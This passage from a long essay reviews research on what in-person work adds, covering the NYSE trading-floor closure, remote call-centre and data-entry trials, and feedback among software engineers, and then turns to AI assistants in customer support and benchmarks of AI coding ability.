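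Closing trading floors had mixed results at other exchanges. McCrank (2020), in *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, reported that some customers of Cboe, an options exchange, could not complete their riskiest and most complex orders with its electronic tools. At CME, the largest futures exchange, the floor had handled about 10% of the business, and the company said that closing it had little effect on trading.

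Complexity may explain when floor traders helped, but not how. The published version of the study uses the two reopenings to examine how they helped. In May the brokers got their D-Orders back and could talk to one another, but the market makers were still away. In June some brokers and market makers could talk face to face again. If the floor's value came only from the brokers' skill and special orders, the May reopening should have restored most of it. If it came from contact between brokers and market makers, June should have added something. Brogaard and colleagues conclude that in-person contact helps pass on valuable information that algorithms lack.

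This is plausible, but besides changing who could talk to whom, the June reopening brought back auctions run by hand, in which the market maker guarantees to fill every order priced better than the closing price. Any improvement in June could have come from what market makers did in the auctions and not from anything they heard. Roesch also says the floor is valuable because clients allow brokers some latitude in how to trade. Brokers could use that latitude from home if the exchange permitted it. Some of the measured loss must therefore come from losing the brokers, and would not have occurred if they could have kept trading from home.

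### More predictable closing auctions

Hu and Murphy studied the same closure, looking at the closing auction and what traders can learn before it happens, and found an improvement. From 3:45pm, the NYSE publishes a running forecast of the closing price based on the orders received so far. At the time of the study, the forecast excluded D-Orders until 3:55pm, five minutes after ordinary traders could last change their orders. In large US stocks between 2011 and 2018, the NYSE forecast just before 3:55pm was off by more than 1% on average, compared with 0.1% on Nasdaq.

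When the floor closed, D-Orders disappeared, and most of the traders who had used them switched to ordinary orders before 3:50pm. Just before 3:55pm, the exchange could match 84% of the auction's final volume, up from 56%. The forecast's average error, which had been unusually large in the turmoil of that March, shrank by more than a percentage point, or about a third, relative to Nasdaq. Both changes reversed when the brokers returned on 26 May, so they are hard to attribute to anything but the floor's closure.

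The evidence that closing prices themselves improved is weaker. If a closing price is efficient, the next morning's trading should not systematically undo it. From 2011 to 2018, about two-thirds of the price jump at the NYSE's close reversed overnight, against just over a quarter on Nasdaq. The NYSE's reversals became smaller while the floor was shut, but the change was not statistically significant. The jump itself grew by about 0.04 percentage points relative to Nasdaq, which looks like a deterioration. Hu and Murphy discount this growth because only about half of it disappeared after the floor reopened, and because supply problems may have hurt companies on the NYSE more than the technology companies on Nasdaq. The later version of *Vestigial Tails?*, published in *Management Science*, puts more weight on the reversals and treats the closure as support for the view that late orders through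 floor brokers make closing prices less efficient.

According to SIFMA's *What the NYSE Floor Closure Means*, the electronic auctions also seemed to be leaving more closing orders unfilled, which the exchange then cancelled. A more accurate forecast doesn't make up for this. Hu and Murphy found a smaller imbalance between buyers and sellers during the closure, but they measured it at 3:55pm, before the auction.

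### The exchange's study and its rival's reply

The exchange published its own research at the end of April 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service, it compared trading in US companies worth more than $500 million in the month before the closure with trading from 23 March to 15 April. Spreads were wider after the closure, and fewer shares were on offer in the last half hour of trading. McCrank reported that the exchange concluded the floor saved investors millions of dollars a day. But the first period included a historic crash and the second a rebound, so the difference can't all be due to the floor.

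The exchange also earns money from the floor. D-Order fees could be more than twice the ordinary auction fees, and Hu and Murphy estimate that these fees brought in $52 million to $101 million in 2018. In early June, NYSE (2020) argued that floor brokers improve closing auctions and cited Brogaard and colleagues in support.

Nasdaq had the opposite interest. Its economists argued against the floor in Markets Media's *Are Designated Market Makers Really Better in Stressed Markets*, reporting that spreads before the close were lower on Nasdaq by 13% while the NYSE's floor was open and by 25% after it shut. But the same figures imply that the NYSE's spreads widened by about 16% relative to Nasdaq's after the floor shut. The comparison is crude, since the companies on the two exchanges differ, but it points in the same direction as the finding of Brogaard and colleagues, despite Nasdaq's interest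 in the opposite result.

### Whether both findings can be right

The two findings are mostly compatible. Brogaard and colleagues measured how costly and how accurate trading was across the day, while Hu and Murphy's firmest result concerns forecasts of a single price, the closing price. That result follows almost automatically from the exchange's rules, because orders that arrive late and stay hidden make early forecasts worse wherever the people entering them sit. Hu and Murphy also suggest that the two findings may be connected, because the privileges at the close may partly subsidize market-making firms with floor operations, which have to keep spreads narrow during the rest of the day.

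The two studies do disagree about the auctions themselves. Roesch says that auction quality fell during the closure, while Hu and Murphy say that it generally rose. The larger price jump at the close could support either view, depending on how much of it the pandemic caused, so this disagreement remains unresolved.

The reopening suggests that much of the floor's closing business didn't depend on a crowd. By 5 June, D-Orders had nearly regained their old share of the closing auction, although the exchange had readmitted only about a quarter of the brokers. Clients evidently wanted to place late orders, and few people were needed on the floor to offer that service.

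### What a description of the job would leave out

The exchange kept going with nobody on the floor, but prices became slightly less accurate, probably in part because brokers could no longer pick up information from the people around them. A list of a floor broker's tasks would include taking orders from clients, looking for a good price and entering trades, all of which software can do in some form, but it would probably leave out overhearing things. The argument from remote work to automation starts from the claim that the whole task passes through a digital channel. Continued trading seems to confirm this, but the information brokers overheard never reached a computer, so more capable software would not have solved the problem by itself.

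The costs also fell mostly on people who had no say in the decision. Wider spreads and less accurate prices cost every investor a little, but a fund choosing between a broker and an algorithm compares only the fees and results on its own trades. The exchange did have some reason to care about the wider costs, because its market share dipped during the closure and began to recover in June, according to SIFMA.

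A trading floor is an unusual workplace, though. Information there may lose its value within minutes, and the people who hold it are often competitors who wouldn't put it in an email. An accountant who needs to know why a client's figures look odd can usually wait an hour for a colleague to reply. The case shows that presence can be valuable in ways a description of the work doesn't capture, but the size of the effect on the NYSE is a poor guide to what to expect in an ordinary office.

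The floor is still open in 2026, with a somewhat smaller role for people. NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) argued that market makers' presence on the floor adds human judgement to especially difficult auctions. But Lichoulas's *NYSE Closing Auction* (2025) reports that since 29 August 2025 floor brokers have exclusively used outside software that automates the entry of D-Orders. The brokers remain, but software has taken over the part of their job that was easiest to describe.

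The exchange has also changed the rules that Hu and Murphy criticized. According to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Smooths Out Auction Imbalances with Quick Rule Tweaks*, it now gives traders fuller information about D-Orders before the close, and it has moved the cutoff for cancelling them from ten seconds before the end of trading to one minute. Hu and Murphy proposed earlier disclosure in 2020 as a way to improve the auction without abolishing D-Orders. If earlier disclosure works, traders will get some of the benefit they had during the closure, while the brokers stay on the floor.

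Another change affects the contact that Brogaard and colleagues thought valuable. Floor brokers can still manually match one client's order to buy with another's order to sell, and market makers used to take part in those trades. In March 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a rule that ends their role (Federal Register, 2026). The Commission received no comments on the proposal.

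## Call centres and data entry

Call-centre agents and data-entry clerks do almost all of their work through a computer, and employers log their output by the minute. In 2023, Bloom expected AI to put these jobs, among others, at risk within three to five years. If jobs that move home easily are also easy to automate, the link should be clearest in these jobs.

Yet employers mostly kept this work in offices until 2020. In *Working Remotely?*, Emanuel and Harrington (2023) report that 6.8% of American phone workers were based at home in 2019. They found this low share puzzling because earlier research suggested that call-centre workers would accept 8% less pay to work at home, and an experiment by Bloom and co-authors at a Chinese travel agency found that agents got 13% more done at home.

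### The effect of home and the people who choose it

Emanuel and Harrington studied the call centres of a large American online retailer. The retailer had hired 344 people to work at home and 1,592 to work on site, and its software sent calls at random to whoever was free in a given queue. The people at home answered 12% fewer calls per hour than those on site. Either working at home made people slower, or slower people applied for the jobs at home. Researchers couldn't tell which before the pandemic, because they hadn't seen how the people hired for the office would do at home. They could measure this after the retailer closed its call centres on 6 April 2020 and the office workers went home.

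The closure splits the original gap into two parts:

12% gap = 8% (remote hires at home compared with office hires at home) + 4% (office hires at home compared with the same people in the office)

The 8% is a selection effect, a difference between two groups of people working in the same kind of place, and it was simple to measure once everyone was at home. The 4% effect of working from home was harder to measure because customers were moving their shopping online and every agent was answering more calls per hour than before. Emanuel and Harrington therefore used difference-in-differences, with the already-remote workers as the comparison group. Relative to that group, the office hires' calls per hour fell by 0.15, or about 4%.

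The remote hires were somewhat older and more of them were parents, which could matter with schools shut, but the result hardly changed when the researchers allowed for age, sex and parenthood. They found no similar shift during the previous holiday rush, when calls also surged. Most reassuringly, people who had chosen to switch to working from home before the pandemic, with the firm's permission, also slowed down, by 3.5%.

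The estimate has been revised, though. An earlier draft, *"Working" Remotely?* (Emanuel and Harrington, 2021), reported that going home had raised productivity by 7% to 8% at the same retailer. *Why we're headed back to the office*, an Economist article reprinted in the Star Tribune, explains that the change came from more precise data, not from correcting a mistake. The new data included schedules showing how long each agent was supposed to be on the phone rather than answering emails or chat messages. During the pandemic the retailer moved the already-remote workers onto written messages slightly more often. Without the schedules, these workers would have seemed to slow down on the phone, making the office hires seem to speed up by comparison. The correction was larger than the final effect, so the safest reading is that working at home made little difference to the number of calls these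 agents answered.

### Newcomers and promotion

The move to remote work made more difference to how well new agents answered calls. Agents hired to work in the office kept customers on hold 11% longer after the move. The increase came from those in their first six months, whose hold times rose 24%. Their customers were also 5% more likely to call back within two days, which often means that the first answer was incomplete. In a survey, one agent said they missed "having neighbors to turn to for assistance". Satisfaction scores didn't change, but only 11% of customers left one and the average was 4.8 out of 5, so a small decline would have been hard to detect.

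Distraction at home seems a poor explanation for the slower work. Agents with children slowed down no more than those without, and agents in a shared room no more than those with a private one.

Working at home also affected careers. It cut the time agents spent in training by 26% and their one-to-one time with managers by 34%. Before the closure, 44% of office hires had won a promotion within a year, compared with 21% of remote hires. This gap disappeared when everyone went home. Emanuel and Harrington suspect that ambitious people had been avoiding remote jobs for this reason, which would explain the selection effect, although they could not test it directly. Their explanation fits the fact that by the winter of 2021, when a return to the office seemed far off, new recruits to nominally on-site jobs were no faster than recruits to remote ones.

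A firm might insist on an office for work that doesn't need one because remote jobs can attract less productive applicants. Emanuel and Harrington estimate that sending one of the retailer's agents home saved $0.96 an hour in office costs and lost $0.63 in output, for a net saving. But advertising the job as remote attracted slower applicants, at a cost of $1.16 an hour. *Working Remotely?* (Emanuel and Harrington 2024), the published version, adds lower staff turnover to the savings and still finds that they may not cover the cost of attracting less productive workers. So before 2020, remote call-centre work was rare partly because of who applied for it. Remote hires made up 17.5% of the retailer's agents in the study before the closure and 64.5% by April 2021.

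### A randomised trial of typing at home

The best experiment on data entry began in January 2017, so the pandemic can't have distorted it. For *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development*, Atkin, Schoar and Shinde (2023) set up a data-entry business in the Indian city of Chennai and hired 235 people on eight-week contracts. They asked each recruit whether they would rather work at home or in the office, then randomly assigned 124 to home and 111 to the office. Both groups had the same laptops, tasks and pay, and had to work 35 hours a week. The home workers came in on Mondays to hand in their work and collect more. Every 15 minutes the laptop's camera took a picture, so that nobody could pass the job to someone else.

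People at home typed 18% fewer correct characters per minute because they were slower and made more mistakes. The loss was 30% on the harder tasks, which included copying out handwriting.

To find out how much of this came from slower learning, Atkin and colleagues separated each worker's first four tasks of a given difficulty, about a day's work, from the later ones. Home workers were 13% slower on the first four tasks and 20% slower on the later ones. The 20% is slightly higher than the overall figure because this calculation weights the tasks differently. About two-thirds of the loss was therefore immediate, and a third came from slower learning.

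| Type of task | Slower at home on the first day | Added by slower learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Hard | 19% | 14% | 33% |
| Both | 13% | 7% | 20% |

Nearly all the difference in learning between office and home workers came from the hard tasks, and most of it appeared in the first week. Managers offered both groups similar support, and the home workers could call a telephone hotline with questions. The obvious remaining difference is that office workers sat near colleagues, although fixed hours may also have helped them. The home workers did less than half of their typing during normal office hours. They also left the keyboard idle slightly more often, but this explains only a small part of the gap.

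The trial and the American study had different results on who wants to work at home. In the trial, recruits who preferred home were 12% faster than the others in typing tests before the job began. But working at home reduced their speed by 27%, compared with 13% for those who preferred the office. Atkin and colleagues attribute part of this difference to family duties, which make people want to be at home and also interrupt them there. The eight-week typing job offered no promotion, so ambitious people had less reason to choose the office than they did at the American retailer.

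In the early rounds, 40 of the 50 people who had asked to work from home but were assigned to the office quit immediately, which nearly ruined the experiment. A bonus of about a week's earnings for staying through the first week fixed this. The main results come from the later rounds, but including the early rounds leaves the 18% figure unchanged.

The 18% can't be applied to remote work in general, because many of these recruits had never worked in a formal office, and homes in Chennai are often crowded and noisy. The Chinese travel agency, by contrast, had sent home only volunteers with at least six months' experience and a room to themselves.

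### A Turkish call centre that got faster

Tempo, a Turkish outsourcing company, sent about 3,500 call-centre agents home in March 2020 and kept them there when restrictions ended. *Remote Work, Employee Mix, and Performance* (Aksoy, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) followed 240 agents who worked for the company throughout. Their calls per hour rose by 9.1% during the lockdowns and later settled 10.5% above the old level. Calls got shorter, while customer ratings and managers' audits held steady or improved. Aksoy and colleagues think agents had to repeat themselves less in a quiet home than in a noisy office.

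| Study | Workers | Comparison | Output at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkin and colleagues | New data-entry workers in India | Random assignment to home or office | 18% lower |
| Emanuel and Harrington | Retail call-centre agents in the US | Office hires sent home, against people already there | 4% lower |
| Aksoy and colleagues | Call-centre agents in Turkey | The same people before and after going home | 10.5% higher |

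The Turkish study has the weakest design of the three because no group stayed in the office. Pay, shifts and software stayed the same, and the researchers adjusted for experience and the type of call, but something else could have shortened the calls over nearly three years. Still, a gain of 10% is large, and it fits the result of the Chinese experiment. The effect of working from home in this kind of job probably depends more on the particular office and homes than on the job itself.

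Tempo also avoided the American retailer's trouble with recruitment. It started hiring in small towns, the share of women among its agents rose from 50% to 76%, and it attracted more graduates without paying more. These changes in staff had no clear effect on output. Tempo did not offer agents a choice between remote and office jobs, so taking a remote one revealed little about their ambitions.

How agents started the job did matter. Among recruits who had applied before the pandemic, some started in the office, with at least four weeks of in-person training, while others started just after it closed and never went in. The remote starters handled more calls at first, because Tempo put them on the phones sooner. The office starters overtook them after about six months and were much less likely to quit. Aksoy and colleagues attribute this to personal contact. But the remote starters also got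 less classroom-style training and began during the worst of the lockdown, so contact may not fully explain the difference.

### One office day a month

*The Value of One Office Day a Month* (Aksoy, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at the same company that tested the effect of in-person contact more directly. It covered 248 remote agents who had volunteered and lived within about 45 minutes of an office. From August 2024 to April 2025, agents with odd staff numbers came in together on one fixed day a month, while those with even numbers stayed at home. On office days, agents did their usual work on their usual laptops. The company added a shuttle ride, shared meals and a chance to talk, but no training.

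Output did not change for five months. Then the agents who came into the office began handling more calls an hour than the others, and they continued to do so after the visits stopped. In the five months after the last visit, they handled 12.4 calls an hour and the others 11.5, a difference of 7.8%. Some of this difference reflects which agents had left by then. Comparing each agent with their own earlier output gives a gain of 5.8%. The slow build-up suggests that agents were learning from one another or from their managers, since an effect that came merely from being pleased to be picked should have appeared at once and faded.

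Aksoy and colleagues also seated people at random. In the following week, desk neighbours were 11 percentage points more likely to be in touch than other pairs, a large increase given the average of 9%. Agents who came in also reported more regular feedback from their team leaders. The trial can't separate the influence of neighbours from that of feedback.

The evidence on quitting is weaker. By the end, 17 of the 124 people in the office-day group had left (13.7%), compared with 26 of the 124 others (21.0%). A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The researchers calculate that the scheme returned five times its cost of about $13,000, but they apply the 7.8% gain to nine months of work, and agents reached that gain only after the visits had ended.

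In the two Turkish results, output rose when everyone went home and rose again when some people came back. These would both make sense if agents handle calls better in a quiet room but improve faster around colleagues. About one working day in twenty together was enough to make a difference. Dingel and Neiman's all-or-nothing rule can't account for such a small need for physical presence.

### Software that suggests answers

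Software can now supply some of the help that newcomers missed when working from home. The best-known evidence, though old by AI standards, comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 support agents for a business-software company that was introducing an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Because the company introduced it in stages, the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it.

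The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

The workers who gained most from the software were thus the same kind who lost most when the American retailer sent everyone home. The percentages aren't comparable because the companies are different, but the pattern is informative. The model had learned from human conversations, and with its help weaker agents began to write more like the best ones. They kept some of the improvement during outages, when the suggestions stopped. Nobody had written rules describing what good agents know, but the chat records contained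 enough of it for software to pass on. So for this job, the gap between codified and tacit knowledge is narrower than it looks.

The best agents increasingly followed the software's suggestions, even though doing so made their work slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that later models will therefore have fewer original answers to learn from when new problems come up. They also warn that their study was not designed to measure employment. A company whose novices have become more productive might hire more of them or develop software that replaces them.

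### Software that answers by itself

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has tried something closer to replacement. Its shopping site Taobao used about 38,000 customer-service workers in 2024, all independent gig workers who answered chats remotely. In May of that year it developed an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of the agent from August 2024, with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Some workers handled every chat themselves. The others let the agent handle the standard chats, monitored it, and stepped in when it got stuck.

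In the summer of 2024, the agent was eligible for fewer than 10% of the chats. The argument from remote work implies that only its limited ability kept it from handling the rest. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is a poor guide to what such a system could handle today. But it shows that a job can be done remotely when AI can do little of it, even a job that people expected to be among the first to be automated.

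Chats became shorter where the software agent worked, and customers came back with the same problem about as often as before, but they rated the service much lower. Humans who took over because the problem was too hard for the software could usually rescue the chat. When they took over because the customer was already annoyed, they often couldn't, and they tended to put in less effort, sending fewer messages and trying fewer solutions. Pay may have contributed, since Alibaba paid by volume alone for standard chats but added a quality bonus for the rest. Intervening before the customer lost patience worked better.

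The workers with AI could give more attention to the chats they still handled alone, and those chats went better. Across all chats, service was faster and its quality was about the same. Alibaba gave the system to all its workers the day after the trial ended.

Companies often report the share of enquiries that their software resolves without a person, but the Taobao trial shows that this figure depends on what is counted. A simpler, rule-based chatbot had already dealt with some customers before they reached this queue, so the total share handled by machines was higher than the AI agent's share. After 43% of the chats in the trial, the customer got in touch again about the same issue within a week, so a company that counts every chat that ends without a human as resolved will overstate how many problems its software solves.

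Newer systems give people a smaller role. Gupta, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe one that answers queries on its own and passes them to a person when its confidence is low. They want people to concentrate on the hardest and rarest problems, and they think the potential of AI agents outside coding and research is still largely untapped. This division of labour makes sense for the company, but it could make the job harder to learn. At the American retailer, workers started with simple questions, such as when a couch would arrive, and earned promotion to more complicated calls. If software takes the simple questions, new workers will have to learn on the difficult ones.

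### Does a loss at home protect a job?

Machines were reducing the demand for data entry long before language models arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues recount that computers cut the need for clerks and bookkeepers because programmers could describe routine work in explicit rules. Data entry is also exposed because its output is easy to check. In the Chennai tasks, every character had one right answer, which let Atkin and colleagues measure the productivity loss from working at home precisely and would let a developer check a machine's work just as easily. Some of the tasks consisted of retyping printed text, which scanning software could already read. As with the lamplighters, companies can also eliminate the job without building a machine that does the same work, by having customers fill in a web form.

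People were still doing data entry in 2017 partly because their wages were low. The trial copied the pay of local data-entry firms, and its basic wage was about $129 a month, or less than a dollar an hour. To compete with that, software has to be very cheap and accurate enough that nobody has to check and correct its output.

Data entry suffered more from distance than either of the call centres did, yet it is still one of the easiest office jobs to automate. The clerks at home lost speed because of interruptions, irregular hours and having nobody nearby to learn from, none of which slows software down. The lost speed can even strengthen the case for automation. If a clerk costs $100 a day and processes 100 forms in the office but only 82 at home, each form costs $1.00 in the office and $1.22 at home. Software that costs $1.10 a form would then save money for a firm that has given up its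 office, but not for one that has kept it.

Whether call-centre agents work faster or slower at home is a poor guide to whether software could do their job. Agents got faster at home in Turkey and slower in the United States, but software that took over their calls would handle much the same conversations in either country, wherever the agents had worked.

An exception arises when remote workers lose information that software would also need. New agents at the American retailer, for example, lost their colleagues' advice. This turned out to be a weak obstacle to automation, at least for written support, because a model could recover much of that knowledge from old chats. Floor brokers, by contrast, left no such record of what they overheard.

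## Software engineers

Software engineers leave fuller records than almost any other office workers, because their systems store every change to the code and every comment colleagues write about it. They also had little trouble switching to remote work in 2020. Dingel and Neiman's rule classifies every job in computing and mathematics as one that can be done from home. If being in an office helps even with entirely digital work, these records should show it.

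*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) used the records of a Fortune 500 online retailer from 2019 to 2024. The retailer's engineers built its website, product catalogue and tools for other departments. On average, they were 29 years old and had been at the firm for 16 months.

### One building or two

An engineer at the retailer writes each change, which the study calls a program, separately from the live code, and colleagues must review it before it goes in. Usually there are two reviewers, one of them from the engineer's own team, and they type comments next to the relevant lines. In 70% of reviews, the reviewer had more experience at the firm than the engineer who wrote the code. One manager described asking senior staff to give reasons for their suggestions so that the engineer would learn from them.

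Before the pandemic, about half of the engineers at headquarters belonged to teams that sat together in one building. Another third belonged to teams split between two buildings, ten minutes' walk apart. Whether a team sat together often depended on whether a desk near the others was free when someone joined. When everyone went home in March 2020, only the one-building teams stopped sitting together, since the split teams had never done so. Emanuel and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences to compare 637 engineers from one-building teams with 418 from split teams.

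This design measures the effect of no longer sitting near one's teammates, not the overall effect of working from home. Both groups went home, so anything that affected them equally, such as quieter rooms or closed schools, cancels out.

While the offices were open, engineers whose teams worked in one building received 1.92 more comments per program (23.9%) than those whose teams were split across buildings. The gap shrank to 7.1% when everyone worked from home. Emanuel and colleagues also compared each engineer with his or her own earlier record and found a loss of 1.47 comments per program, or 18.3%.

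Comments from people outside the team hardly changed, which is the best check on this result. If the one-building teams had been doing work before March that needed more discussion, outsiders should have commented more on it too.

Engineers who sat near their teammates asked 48% more follow-up questions in writing, even though they could have asked aloud. Such exchanges account for about half of the total effect. These engineers also got comments from a wider range of people. Many engineers preferred to ask for a review in person, although the review itself took place on a screen. The study could not count spoken advice, so the full loss was probably larger than 18%.

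The lost comments included helpful ones. Emanuel and colleagues paid outside engineers to rate 5,377 comments, then trained a model on those ratings to predict the ratings of all 174,014. The number of comments the model predicted to be helpful fell by 23%. The model matched the human ratings only 64% to 78% of the time, so it is safer to conclude that helpful comments fell about as much as the rest than that they fell more.

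### A ten-minute walk

Engineers whose teammates worked in the other headquarters building received no more feedback than engineers whose teammates were several states away. The reason seems to be how the retailer held meetings. Teams met daily for ten to fifteen minutes, and few people would walk ten minutes each way for that. The firm also had an informal rule, "one Zoom, all Zoom", under which everyone joined by video if one person could not be in the room. One colleague in the other building could therefore move the whole meeting online, along with the chat before and after it.

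Even two engineers in the same building exchanged 14.5% less feedback if one of their teammates was in another building. When a new recruit could not find a desk near the team, the existing members wrote 1.71 fewer comments on each program they reviewed for one another than members of teams whose new recruit sat nearby. This estimate comes from only 16 teams, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

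For this kind of work, then, going to the office rather than working from home helps only if an engineer's colleagues are in the same building. An engineer who commutes to a different building gets about as much feedback as one whose colleagues are in another state.

### Who lost feedback and who gained time

The effect varied widely with age, experience and sex.

| Engineers in one-building teams | Comments lost per program, compared with similar engineers in split teams |
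|---|---|
| Under 16 months at the firm | 2.03 |
| 16 months or more | 1.13 |
| Under 29 years old | 2.47 |
| 29 or older | 0.39 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Women | 3.71 |
| Men | 1.01 |

Engineers who were neither young nor new to the firm lost nothing that the study could detect.

Women clearly lost more feedback than men, though the size of their loss is uncertain because they made up only 19% of the sample. Women had received more comments than men in one-building teams and fewer in split teams. Once apart from their teammates, women got feedback from 14.7% fewer people on each program, while the number for men barely changed. Emanuel and colleagues infer that women were more reluctant to ask for help at a distance. Unwanted advice from men doesn't seem to explain the extra comments in the office, because women also lost comments from female colleagues and received fewer rude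 comments when they sat with their team.

Teaching takes time, and experienced engineers (those with at least 16 months at the firm) did most of it. While the offices were open, experienced engineers who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month than those in split teams. After the closure, they gained 0.58 programs a month relative to those in split teams, a large gain given that engineers typically wrote about two. Newer engineers gained 0.30. Emanuel and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to what the newcomers had learned before the offices closed, though the newcomers also had fewer comments to answer.

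These counts cover only the retailer's main codebase, so part of the change could be work moving between it and other code. Later data covering everything the engineers wrote show the same pattern. After the firm called people back for three days a week, engineers whose teammates were all at headquarters wrote 11.7% fewer programs than those on scattered teams, and experienced engineers accounted for the difference. When the researchers presented this at the firm, a senior engineer called it "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home and had worried that this was only because she was mentoring less.

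Newer software engineers learned less when they worked remotely, but a count of finished programs does not measure that loss. A manager who relied on such a count in the summer of 2020 would have concluded that remote work was a success.

### Code quality, pay and resignations

The retailer's data on code quality start in December 2020, too late to compare quality before and after the offices closed, so Emanuel and colleagues studied the return to the office instead. The firm asked for two days a week in the office in 2022 and three in 2023, but attendance averaged 0.6 days and 1.9 days. By then headquarters had a single building, so they compared teams based entirely there with teams that had at least one member elsewhere.

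The first return made no visible difference. During the second, engineers on the headquarters teams were 2.2 percentage points less likely to add files that someone deleted within six months, which happens in 15% of programs and is a sign of wasted or badly written code. They were also 1.4 points less likely to introduce a fault so serious that the firm immediately undid the change, which happens in 3.5% of programs. The improvements were about twice as large for new and young engineers.

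The first return failed, even though one day a month was enough at the Turkish call centre. This may be because the Turkish agents came in together on a fixed day, whereas the retailer let engineers choose their days, and at 0.6 days a week many of them must have missed each other. In the second return, 58% of the headquarters teams had at least one day a month when everybody was present.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on comments. Engineers on scattered teams were older and had been at the firm longer, and desk availability no longer determined who joined which kind of team. Nearly half of the engineers spent time on both kinds, so the researchers could compare the same person's work on each. But the records of comments end in December 2020, so nobody observed whether feedback recovered after the return to the office. It is reasonable to infer that better feedback produced the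 better code, but the evidence for the two comes from separate periods.

There is also some evidence that the training lasted. While everyone was working from home, engineers who had sat with their teams before the closure were 3.1 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious fault than similar engineers from other teams, and their code was better the more months they had spent in such a team. But the average rate was only 3.5%, so the gap seems too large to come from comments alone, and some of it may reflect which engineers those teams had attracted.

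In the first version of their paper, from 2023, Emanuel and colleagues reported that sitting near coworkers reduced engineers' early pay rises and increased later ones. In their June 2026 revision, they instead report similar total pay in both kinds of team, before and after the closure. They suggest that the retailer rewarded engineers for doing better than their own teammates, so engineers earned nothing extra when everyone on their team had learned more.

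During the closure, 1.2% of engineers from one-building teams left for a better job each month, compared with 0.9% of those from split teams. By the time it ended, almost a quarter of the first group and about a sixth of the second had left. The difference was concentrated among women and young engineers, who had also received the most additional feedback. There was no such gap in dismissals, layoffs or other resignations. A firm that trains people well therefore loses part of the benefit to its competitors, which gives it a reason to train less. While its offices were closed, this firm hired older engineers whom other companies had already trained, an early instance of a wider decline in junior hiring.

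### Output per hour in an Indian IT company

*Work from Home and Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2023), a study of IT professionals in India, seems to contradict the finding that engineers got more done apart. It covered over 10,000 skilled employees of a technology company before and during the months at home. Output fell slightly, hours rose, and output per hour fell by 8% to 19%. For example, someone who used to finish 40 units of work in 40 hours and now finishes 39 in 46 produces 2.5% less overall but 15% less per hour.

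The main reason Gibbs and colleagues give is that communicating took more time. People spent longer in meetings and on coordination, and had much less uninterrupted time to work. An earlier manuscript, *Work from Home & Productivity* (2022), reports that work outside normal business hours rose by 18%.

The two studies differ in what they count and what they compare. The American study counts programs per month, so an engineer who wrote more by working longer would look more productive. It also compares two groups that both moved to remote work, so if video meetings took equal time from both, its results would not show the loss. The Indian study compares the same employees before and after the move, so its results reflect the meetings but also the pandemic's effects, such as illness and crowded homes.

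Emanuel and colleagues offer another explanation for such conflicts: studies that find gains from remote work tend to measure how much experienced people produce, while those that find losses tend to look at quality or at people still learning. They also accept that remote work has gone consistently worse in developing countries. This pattern seems the more natural explanation for the Indian result, since the company's losses were in output per hour and came largely from time spent coordinating. At the American retailer, experienced engineers gained most from working apart, mainly because they taught less.

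### How much programming software can do

Since then, AI models have taken over much of the writing of code. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes successfully half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. On METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

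Two outside analyses suggest that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers needed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would turn a 27-hour horizon into 12 or 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for models, so early progress through that range was easier than it looked. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with task length, so the same objection doesn't apply to the more recent gains.

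A model's time horizon on test tasks can overstate the length of the tasks it can complete at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use by their own staff. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam converted the estimates from a different benchmark index, but the conversion is unlikely to explain gaps that large. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, and much office programming has neither. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

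Another benchmark, FrontierCode, comes closer to judging code as a reviewer at the retailer would, by whether it is good enough to accept. Its tasks come from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the people who maintain those projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, setting out what they would require before accepting a change. A solution earns marks for correctness, tests, style and fit with the existing code, but scores zero if it breaks any condition the maintainer considers essential.

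Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, made the tasks in the company's benchmark larger and the conditions stricter. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a new best score of 49.1%. The share of solutions that maintainers would accept must be somewhat higher than the score, because a rejected solution scores zero and an accepted one usually gets less than full marks.

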